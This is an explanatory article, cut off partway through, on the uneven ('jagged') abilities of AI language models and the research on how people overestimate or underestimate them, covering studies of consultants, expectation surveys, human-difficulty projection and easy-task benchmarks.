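# Uneven AI abilities and the misjudgement of how strong AI systems are

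## What does it mean to misjudge a system with uneven abilities?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and the best of them can write software, summarise books and prove theorems. Like people, they are better at some things than others, but their mix of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a person's, and people often overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

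Two results from late 2026 illustrate the range of AI abilities. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but very hard to learn anything from. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

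The comparison is a little unfair because these are different systems, but the same gap also appears within a single model. Claude Fable 5 does very well on reasoning and coding leaderboards, yet it solved 3.5% of the simple visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), on which three people averaged 96.1%. Someone would expect too much of such systems at counting mugs after hearing only about the proof, or far too little of them at mathematics after seeing only the mugs.

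### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers call this kind of unevenness "jagged". The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in September 2023 and later published in *Organization Science*. The paper describes a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. Tasks that look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

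They tested the idea on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each consultant first did a warm-up task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with GPT-4 (the strongest model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it. Of the consultants, 385 worked through up to 18 small tasks around the launch of a new shoe, such as thinking of ten ideas, segmenting the market and writing the press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at such tasks. The other 373 got a business case in which they had to tell a chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes held details that changed the answer. GPT-4 missed those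 details when a consultant simply pasted everything in.

On the shoe tasks, AI helped consultants finish 12.2% more tasks, work 25.1% faster and produce answers that human graders rated 32% higher on average. (Accounts from 2023 often give 40% for quality, as does Mollick's summary *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, but the published paper gives 32%.) AI made consultants less accurate on the brand case. The share who reached the right recommendation was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the prompting instruction, though the evidence that the instruction itself did harm is weak. AI users also finished sooner, and graders who did not know the right answer found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

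This result rests on one task on which using GPT-4 hurt performance, and the researchers and the firm designed that task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment shows that skilled people, with their bonuses partly at stake, can follow an AI system into an error they would mostly have avoided alone. It doesn't show how often ordinary work contains such traps, and GPT-4 as of April 2023 is a poor guide to what current models get wrong. The study measured correctness, time and coherence, but not how likely the consultants thought GPT-4 was to get the case right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues interpret the drop in correctness as over-reliance, which seems right, since nobody had to use GPT-4's answer. But a consultant can paste in an answer she half doubts because she is short of time, which is a different mistake from overrating the system.

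The second term, "jagged intelligence", came in July 2024, in a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. He meant that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get very silly ones wrong. His example, from two days earlier, was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied to Karpathy within three minutes with a link to it. Karpathy answered that he might well have come across it before. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase.

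The meaning of "jagged" shifted slightly. The 2023 "jagged frontier" was about people working with AI, while Karpathy was describing the model on its own. Most later writers follow Karpathy and use "jagged" to describe a capability profile, which is a system's level of performance on each of a set of tasks rather than one overall score.

This observation is much older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines could be superhuman at some things and hopeless at others that seem basic. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea, known as Moravec's paradox, as the finding that high-level reasoning needs relatively little computation and low-level perception needs a lot. The mugs example fits the paradox, but the example of the two decimal numbers doesn't, because comparing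 them takes almost no perception. Today's jaggedness is therefore not just Moravec's paradox.

### Uneven compared with what?

People have uneven abilities too; a good accountant, for example, may be a terrible cook. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore judge a model's jaggedness against the typical performance of a group of people. They count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones, and as jagged only to the extent that they differ.

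Because jaggedness is measured against people's abilities, a system that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would be perfectly smooth. A pocket calculator is extremely jagged, since it is far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else. A model can also become more or less jagged without changing, if it is compared with experts instead of average adults, or if either the model or the people are allowed to use a search engine.

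People have long experience of how abilities go together in other people. Karpathy, quoted in The Indian Express, says that many kinds of human knowledge and problem-solving ability are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of language models, similarly observes that skill at one thing often predicts a person's skill at similar things. For example, anyone who can follow a proof about fluid dynamics can count mugs. This inference is so safe with people that it usually goes unnoticed, but it may fail with a language model.

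Human experience is some guide to which tasks will be hard for a model. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that take in both images and text, on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models too, and the better models resembled the children more closely. The resemblance was far from complete, because the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation (imagining how an object looks when turned). Within a single task, the children and models agreed even less. For instance, flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for the children, but harder for the models. The partial match may be part of the problem, because people would soon stop relying on their own experience if it were always wrong.

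### Ability, and what a test catches of it

Saying that someone has misjudged a model requires something to compare the judgement with. Usually this is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

A score of this kind often comes from a single try at each question, which isn't enough to measure the model's reliability. Reliability means how consistently a system succeeds over repeated tries and close variants of a task. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly on 97% of tries, each independent of the others. It will answer correctly four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The lower number is more useful to somebody who wants to hand over a routine job and stop checking.

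If a model does a task correctly three times and fails the fourth time, it is unclear whether it has the ability. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how much of that ability a system shows on a given occasion and under given conditions. A pianist with a broken wrist, for example, still knows the sonata but can't play it. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail easy questions because they lack the ability or because they have it but use it inconsistently, and a single wrong answer is consistent with both explanations.

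Testers try to bring a model's performance closer to its competence through elicitation, which can involve prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. A model that gets the product of two twelve-digit numbers wrong in plain text may get it right once it can run code. A tester who withheld the code tool would correctly record a failure, but would still mislead a customer whose version of the model has the tool.

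Calibration, as used here, describes the person judging the system, not the system itself. It is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen, she is well calibrated. Calibration is valuable but limited. Someone who knows that a model solves half the questions in a set can say "50%" for every question and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones the model will solve.

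### Three different judgements

Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that they told him to walk. A reader might conclude that chatbots can't handle this question, and might also conclude that they aren't very intelligent or that they won't be able to replace anybody for decades.

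People slide from one of these conclusions to the next, often within a sentence, but they are claims about different things: what a system can do on a particular task now, how strong it is overall, and how fast it will improve. Someone can be right about one and badly wrong about another. The same article, from April 2026, noted that leading systems failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. That was a fair description at the time, but it would have been a poor forecast for the year. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored OpenAI's newest model at 62.7% under its standard test conditions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

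A signed error, the estimate minus the measured result, shows whether someone has overestimated or underestimated a system. Suppose a user expects a model to answer 90% of questions about pictures correctly, and it answers 50%. Her error is +40 points, an overestimate. She expects it to score 50% on competition mathematics, and it scores 90%, so her error there is −40 points, an underestimate. Her average error is zero, but she judged the model poorly, because the average size of her errors is 40 points. When a system has uneven abilities, there is a constant risk that errors will cancel out like this, and a general claim that "people overrate AI" may be true or false depending on which tasks the researcher picked.

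The measured result also depends on the test conditions. If someone guesses that a model will score 60% on a test, and it scores 40% without tools and 75% with them, she has overestimated it by 20 points or underestimated it by 15. Both figures are correct, and deciding which one applies would require her to have said whether she meant the model with or without tools.

With that settled, a judgement about a present task is fairly easy to score. Put the car question to a chatbot a hundred times in several wordings, count the sensible answers, and compare the count with the guess. Forecasts of progress mostly need patience: the forecaster names a benchmark, a score and a date, and then everybody waits. (Plenty of forecasts are too vague for this, but the remedy is well known.)

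Misjudging overall strength is harder to define, because it's unclear what measured result to compare the judgement with. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) set seven models programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The two leaders were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and their scores on the individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. On 14 tasks the two were at least 40 points apart, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Averaging over all the tasks gives a winner, but even within programming, a somewhat different choice of tasks might well put the other model ahead.

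The choice of weights matters more when a comparison covers different subjects. Suppose system A scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on pictures, while system B scores 60 and 55. If both subjects count equally, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If pictures count for 60% of the total, B leads by 57 to 54. More testing won't settle which system is stronger, because the disagreement is about the weights, not the scores. If abilities were as closely correlated in AI systems as Karpathy says they are in people, the weights would hardly matter, because the same system would lead at nearly everything. Whether they are correlated closely enough for a single number to be meaningful is a factual question about models, and two subjects are too few to answer it.

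Some forecasts have the same problem. Suppose two forecasters predict when AI's overall strength will reach human level. If they give different weights to mathematics and other abilities, they could watch the same models for ten years and still disagree about whether it had happened. A forecast of when a model will pass 90% on a particular benchmark avoids this problem because everyone can check the result.

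## How do people infer what a system can do from what they have seen it do?

Most chatbot users see a system answer a handful of questions and guess from those how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people who have seen a system answer one question revise their beliefs about how it will answer another. For example, someone who watches a model solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to manage primary school sums, but won't conclude anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

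### How one answer changes people's expectations

Vafa and colleagues recruited people online and showed them pairs of questions. Each respondent read one question and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. She then saw how a model had answered the other question and estimated again for the first. The change in her estimate shows how much she thought she could infer about the model's performance on one question from its answer to the other. The survey didn't name any model, so respondents were judging language models in general.

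The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of puzzles meant to be difficult for language models. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, as might be expected when one question is about a television sitcom and the other is about arithmetic. The researchers therefore used the early responses to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and in later rounds they asked mostly about those pairs. The resulting 18,972 examples contain more belief changes than a random sample would.

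BERT predicted the changes quite well, with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 pairs kept for testing. This means that if one pair had changed most respondents' beliefs and another hadn't, BERT gave the first pair the higher probability 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula that used only whether the model's answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. People's expectations therefore depend heavily on what the two questions are about, and people agree enough for a program to learn the pattern.

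Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. The researchers ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs of questions, and it predicted an average 46% chance of a belief change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both numbers may be too high, because BERT was trained partly on pairs picked for being likely to change beliefs, but the difference between them matches the survey responses. In one of the random pairs, a respondent sees a model's answer to a basic question about colour, then judges whether it would correctly answer a complex chemistry question. BERT predicted that a correct answer about colour would probably change nothing, but a wrong one would make people doubt the model's chemistry. One respondent explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

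Most people would draw the same conclusion about a student, and it would usually be right. Vafa and colleagues ran a small side experiment to test whether this kind of inference works as well for language models. They collected answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles from 15 people and from language models, and repeated the survey with these answers. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which were which, so they couldn't have applied a different rule to AI. When they were confident that an answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often if a person had given it. Two topics and 15 people are a narrow basis, but this is the most direct evidence in the paper that expectations suited to people fit language models poorly.

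Researchers can make the same mistake. Some social scientists now use language models in place of human participants, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns them against assuming that a model with one ability also has the abilities that accompany it in people. A model that can define "metaphor" may be unable to pick out the metaphors in a text, a kind of failure that critics call "potemkin understanding". Vafa and colleagues found a similar case in Llama-2, an older model from Meta. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to say in which of two stories the narrator had done something clearly wrong. One narrator had stabbed a man, and the other had taken away his son's games as a punishment.

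### When the better model does worse

These mistakes matter because people's beliefs decide what they use a model for. On a benchmark, every model faces the same questions. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and they choose differently for different models. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

performance in use = Σₓ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question, and h(x | f) is the share of the model's use that goes to x. The value of t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With a better model, t is 1 for more questions, but people may also respond to it by asking questions it can't answer, which changes h.

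In the paper's example, two models can both do arithmetic perfectly. Model A can't do anything else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Model B is better, because it can answer everything A can and more. Suppose a user correctly works out that A is good only for arithmetic, and gives it nothing else. She then finds that B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, and assumes it can do all mathematics. If she gives B equal numbers of questions from all three subjects, A will be right every time and B only two thirds of the time.

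Whether she should have stayed with A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose she has 100 questions in each subject. Model A answers 100 correctly and leaves 200 undone, while B answers 200 correctly and 100 incorrectly. She is better off with B, even though she has misjudged it, if a wrong answer harms her less than a right answer helps her, and better off with A if it harms her more, as it might in medicine.

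Vafa and colleagues also prove that a worse model can outperform a better one in use if the better model gets at least one question wrong and the worse model gets at least one right, which is true of almost any two models. They prove it by imagining people who give the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. Nobody behaves like that, so the proof shows that a reversal is possible but not whether it happens in practice.

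The researchers scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. If b is the probability a person gives to the model answering correctly, a right answer earns b points and a wrong answer earns α(1 − b) points. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers and corresponds to a more cautious user. With α = 1, the user relies on the model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, while with α = 99 she wants to be 99% sure.

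These are the scores that Vafa and colleagues report for four of the eight models:

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Alpaca, a small and weak model, ranked last at 50% and first at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, so people may do worse with them when mistakes would be serious.

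The table only weakly supports that conclusion. The best and worst models are 0.103 apart at the 50% threshold but only 0.013 apart at 99%. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions and gave no standard errors, so the order at 99% could be partly due to chance. GPT-4 also still ranked first at 90%, already a cautious threshold.

In the scores at 99%, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so each score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions that the model gets wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 and Alpaca's 0.392 both mean that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance on questions that it fails. People seem to be far too confident in both models on these questions, and the difference between the two is tiny. The formula counts this confidence against the model, even though someone who insisted on being 99% sure wouldn't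 use the model on a question where she gave it a 60% chance.

The beliefs in this comparison are also simulated, which is a more basic problem. The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would have believed after seeing each model's answers, and the only information BERT had about a model was whether it got the earlier question right. GPT-4 got more of the earlier questions right, so the simulated people became more confident in it generally, including on questions it would get wrong. This could happen with any strong model, even one whose strengths and weaknesses matched a person's exactly, so the reversal doesn't clearly show that uneven abilities mislead people.

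All eight models are also old, and models from 2025 and 2026 fail on different questions. People have changed too, because many have now used chatbots for years, and Vafa and colleagues expect experience to change how people generalize. Their survey is good evidence that people's expectations follow a pattern, but the table doesn't show whether a careful user in 2026 should prefer a weaker model.

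### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a more specific account of the pattern. They think people treat a task that is hard for humans as hard for AI too, which they call "human projection". In their model, a person's idea of how difficult a task is for an AI system is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

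If λ is 0, the person judges the system without regard to what people find hard, and if λ is 1, she assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the system.

People combine this with a sensible idea about ability, which is that able people do better on everything, and that hard questions are the best way to recognise them. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 70% and 10%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the usual rule for updating probabilities:

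| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Right answer to a hard question | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86% |
| Right answer to an easy question | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14% |

The teacher learns most from a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one. This reasoning works well for pupils, but it can lead her to overestimate or underestimate a language model. Suppose the pupil is actually a model that gets 82% of questions right, however hard people find them. If she sees it solve a hard question, she will expect it to get about 91% of easy questions right, which is too many. If she sees it fail an easy question, she will expect it to get only about 17% of hard questions right, which is far too few. Which mistake she makes depends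 on the answer she happens to see. The Navier–Stokes proof and the miscounted mugs can mislead people in opposite directions in the same way.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, and gave them to adults recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The adults found some questions much harder than others. ChatGPT got just over 82% right, but a question's difficulty for the adults barely predicted whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly.

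The researchers then asked 911 other people to solve ten of the questions each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered them correctly, with small bonuses for accurate estimates. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and about 65% of the hardest. It actually got around 80% right at every level of difficulty, so people overestimated it on the easiest questions and underestimated it on the hardest. These errors cancelled out, so the average estimate over all questions, 80%, was almost exactly right.

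Dreyfuss and Raux asked another 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do, without mentioning AI. As questions got harder, these estimates fell about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. People may only partly believe that the questions humans find hard are also hard for AI, but a high opinion of ChatGPT could explain much of the difference. Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than the average person, and people expect someone very able to struggle less with hard questions. The participants who thought most highly of other people's mathematics gave estimates for a person that fell about as steeply as those for ChatGPT.

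In the next part of the experiment, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on either an easy or a hard question, then revised their estimate for a different hard question. A success raised their estimates more if the question was hard for people. The share of adults who answered incorrectly was about 80 percentage points higher for the hard questions ChatGPT got right than for the easy ones, and the researchers estimated that this difference added about 13 points of confidence. A failure lowered estimates more if the question was easy, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only about 5 points. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that people make too much of hard successes than that they make too much of easy failures. One possible reason is that participants were always making predictions about a hard question, and an easy question may have seemed less relevant.

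This result is compatible with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. The survey measured whether people changed their minds at all after an answer, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how much the difficulty of the question mattered. A person may nearly always react to a failure and still not care much whether the question was easy.

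### All or nothing

If people think of ability as one quantity, they may give a system all of the tasks or none of them. Dreyfuss and Raux show this mathematically for a manager who projects human difficulty completely onto AI (λ = 1) and has to assign easy and hard tasks to people or AI. If she doesn't use AI, she never sees it work, so she has no evidence to correct a low opinion of it. If she uses it for one kind of task, she will come to think it is better or worse than people overall, and will then use it for both kinds or neither. She never settles on using AI only for the tasks it does better than people. As the technology improves, she adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

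Their experiment tested this with mathematics questions. People got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system got 66% of both. The best plan was therefore to give people the easy questions and AI the hard ones. With ten questions of each kind, that would give 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 if AI did everything and 10.1 if people did. Before making their final choice, participants practised on 60 questions, each time choosing a person or the AI system and then seeing whether the answer was right.

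Some participants saw a system called Morgan with a human-like logo, while others saw the same system described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but an earlier version of the experiment with 309 people also found that fewer gave everything to the black box. It did not find that more people chose the best plan with the black box. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants hadn't realised which questions were hard for people, and the later version told them. The experiment suggests that making a system seem human encourages people to assume its abilities go together as a person's do.

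Some failures can also look worse than they are because a person would be less likely to make them. ParentData, an American website about pregnancy and parenting, has a chatbot that matches each question to the closest answer in a collection its staff have checked. Sometimes it picks the wrong one. A parent who asks for the best brand of car seat, for example, might get advice on where in the car to install the seat, or on baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have misunderstood the question in the first way.

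Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from the chatbot, followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the rest saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange answers reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. They also made people about nine percentage points less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to a list of articles. Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as a mistake, because the chatbot always gives the answer that scores as most similar to the question, so a strange failure is no worse a sign than an understandable one. This seems a little too strong, because a system that confuses car seats with baby food may have a poor measure of similarity, which would cause other mistakes too. But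 if both kinds of failure signal trouble equally often, people are marking the chatbot down just because its answers are strange.

### When human difficulty is a good guide

In some areas, how difficult humans find a task is a useful guide to how well AI does on it, as in the *LEVANTE-bench* comparison of models with children. Dreyfuss and Raux don't rule this out, and they point out that their ChatGPT data come from an older model. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own difficulty ratings were much less helpful for predicting their accuracy.

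A manager who relies on human difficulty to predict what an AI system can do may therefore do well in one field and badly in another, without any sign of which case she is in. If tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system, her rule gives good predictions with little effort. If human and AI difficulty are unrelated, as in the ChatGPT data, she will overrate the system on tasks people find easy and underrate it on tasks they find hard. Results from school mathematics can't show which case is more common in everyday work, because that depends on the tasks as much as on the people.

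*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. It covers three studies with 24 tasks, such as writing a short thank-you note. The finding fits with the overestimates on easy mathematics questions, but the two aren't quite the same, because an AI system can write a good thank-you note and still save no time if explaining what to write takes as long as writing it.

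People don't always think less of an AI system when they see it fail. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser to look up health information and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, the students often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. Earlier research that Seymour and colleagues review found that people tend to see AI as a single intelligence and overestimate it, but underestimate it if their first experiences reveal its weaknesses. If that is right, people's estimates of a system depend on the order in which they see successes and failures, as well as on how hard the tasks were.

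### Longer and more confident answers

Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether ChatGPT's answers were right. Ordinary users often have to judge this for themselves, and if they mistake a wrong answer for a right one, they will generalize from a success that never happened. This is more likely on subjects they know little about, such as tax law, than on tasks they can easily check, such as counting mugs.

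In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell whether a language model's answer is right. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some saw exam questions from MMLU answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants rated a right answer as more likely to be right than a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

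The models' internal probabilities were a better guide than this to whether an answer was right. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so researchers can measure how much probability it gives to its own answer. That probability was higher for the right answer than for the wrong one about 75% of the time on the exam questions and 78% on the trivia. The explanations that people read didn't include this information.

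Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. This may be partly due to the researchers' choice of questions. They deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM2 50%. Someone used to a chatbot doing better on everyday questions could have had reasonable expectations and still been overconfident here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

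In another experiment, the researchers kept the answers the same but changed how the models presented them. The models wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty or gave a longer explanation. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the researchers found no real difference between the two.

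It is reasonable to trust an answer less when its author admits to being unsure, but this can mislead people when the wording is unrelated to how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" when that probability was low. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to how often the answers were right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but the researchers selected these cases from responses they already had. No participant had used a model that consistently expressed its confidence this way, so it isn't clear how people would react to one over weeks of use.

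Citations can have a similar effect to length. In the Copilot study by Seymour and colleagues, students found answers with citations more trustworthy but didn't feel a need to check them. When students checked a fact, they often used the same sources as Copilot. The study was small and didn't measure how accurate the answers were, so it doesn't show how often that trust is misplaced.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is a general danger of language models. A search engine gives people several documents to compare, while a chatbot gives them one fluent answer, which they may accept because it sounds plausible. The essay calls this "Epistemia". It reports no experiment, but Steyvers and colleagues' results on length fit this part of the argument well. The essay also claims that nothing inside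 a language model separates true continuations from false ones. That is hard to reconcile with the internal probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the human readers did.

Whether better wording can solve the problem depends on how well a model can estimate its own chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. They still tended to be overconfident, and only the Claude models seemed to become less overconfident as they became more capable. Honest estimates from a model would help users choose which tasks to give it, but they would still give it too many.

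## Why do strong systems fail easy tasks, and what does a failure prove?

The question about the steaming coffee mugs comes from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of its 544 prompts combine a picture with text and the rest are text alone. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Others involve simple sums, everyday physics or formatting instructions, and none needs specialist knowledge.

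Kelly and colleagues gave the exam they built to 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure the researchers call "family pass⁴".

### Right once and right every time

The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four: an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning. A model passes a family only if it solves all four versions consistently over repeated tries, giving four correct answers for each version and 16 in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

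Asking for 16 correct answers lowers any score short of perfection. If a model answers each prompt correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the share of families it passes will be

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The top models' 85.8% is lower than their single-try scores but far higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on single tries and passed 92.4% of the families. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of the families.

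The mistakes must therefore cluster on certain questions. Suppose a model never makes a mistake in 90% of the families and answers each prompt in the other 10% correctly only 70% of the time. It still scores 97% on single tries, but it passes about 90% of the families, because it almost never answers every prompt correctly in a family where it makes mistakes.

This is fairly good news for users. If mistakes cluster, most easy jobs are safe and a few are very unreliable, and a user can find out which kind she has by trying the same job twenty times. If mistakes were spread evenly, she would have to check every answer, because each would carry a 3% risk of error. Rojas warns that small error rates compound over a task with many steps. At 97% per step, a chain of 23 steps would fail slightly more often than it succeeded. But that calculation assumes mistakes are independent, so a real chain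 might do much better, or much worse if it includes one of the unreliable steps.

Kelly and colleagues also measured how the models did when they only had to succeed once in four tries. The top five then solved every family. The weakest of the 18 solved nearly every family too, but passed only 18.6% on the strict measure. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the weakest. This suggests that the weaker models have most of the abilities but use them very inconsistently.

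But some of those single successes could be luck. If the plausible answers to a counting question are three, four and five, someone who guesses at random will be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time. Guessing five colours in the right order is unlikely, so a success on the neon sign is better evidence of ability than a success on the mugs.

### An exam made of failures

Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts in which people showed off silly mistakes by new models. They wrote new questions of the same kinds and tried each one four times on five models from the first half of 2026. They kept a question only if any model got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it with common sense, and that a failure would look absurd beside the model's other abilities.

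That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the scores don't show how often models fail easy questions in general. Suppose someone writes 1,000 easy questions and throws away the 950 that every model tested gets right. A new model then misses 3% of the remaining 50. If it would also have answered the other 950 correctly, its error rate on all 1,000 is 0.15%.

People also make mistakes on this exam. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, below the top models' 96% to 98%. The selection of questions raised the raters' average, because the final set includes only those that at least three of the four answered correctly. The 90.8% isn't comparable with the 85.8%, since it covers single attempts. But nobody would conclude from the raters' mistakes that they can't count or name colours. They presumably misread a question or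 looked too quickly.

### Cars, clocks and a stopwatch

The question of whether to walk or drive when taking a car somewhere 50 metres away spread online in February 2026, usually with a car wash as the destination. R&D World reports that the AI company Opper asked 53 models once each, and 42 wrongly said to walk. This is a reasonable measure of how common the mistake was that month, but a single run is weak evidence about any particular model, since one that recommends driving half the time could have ended up in either group.

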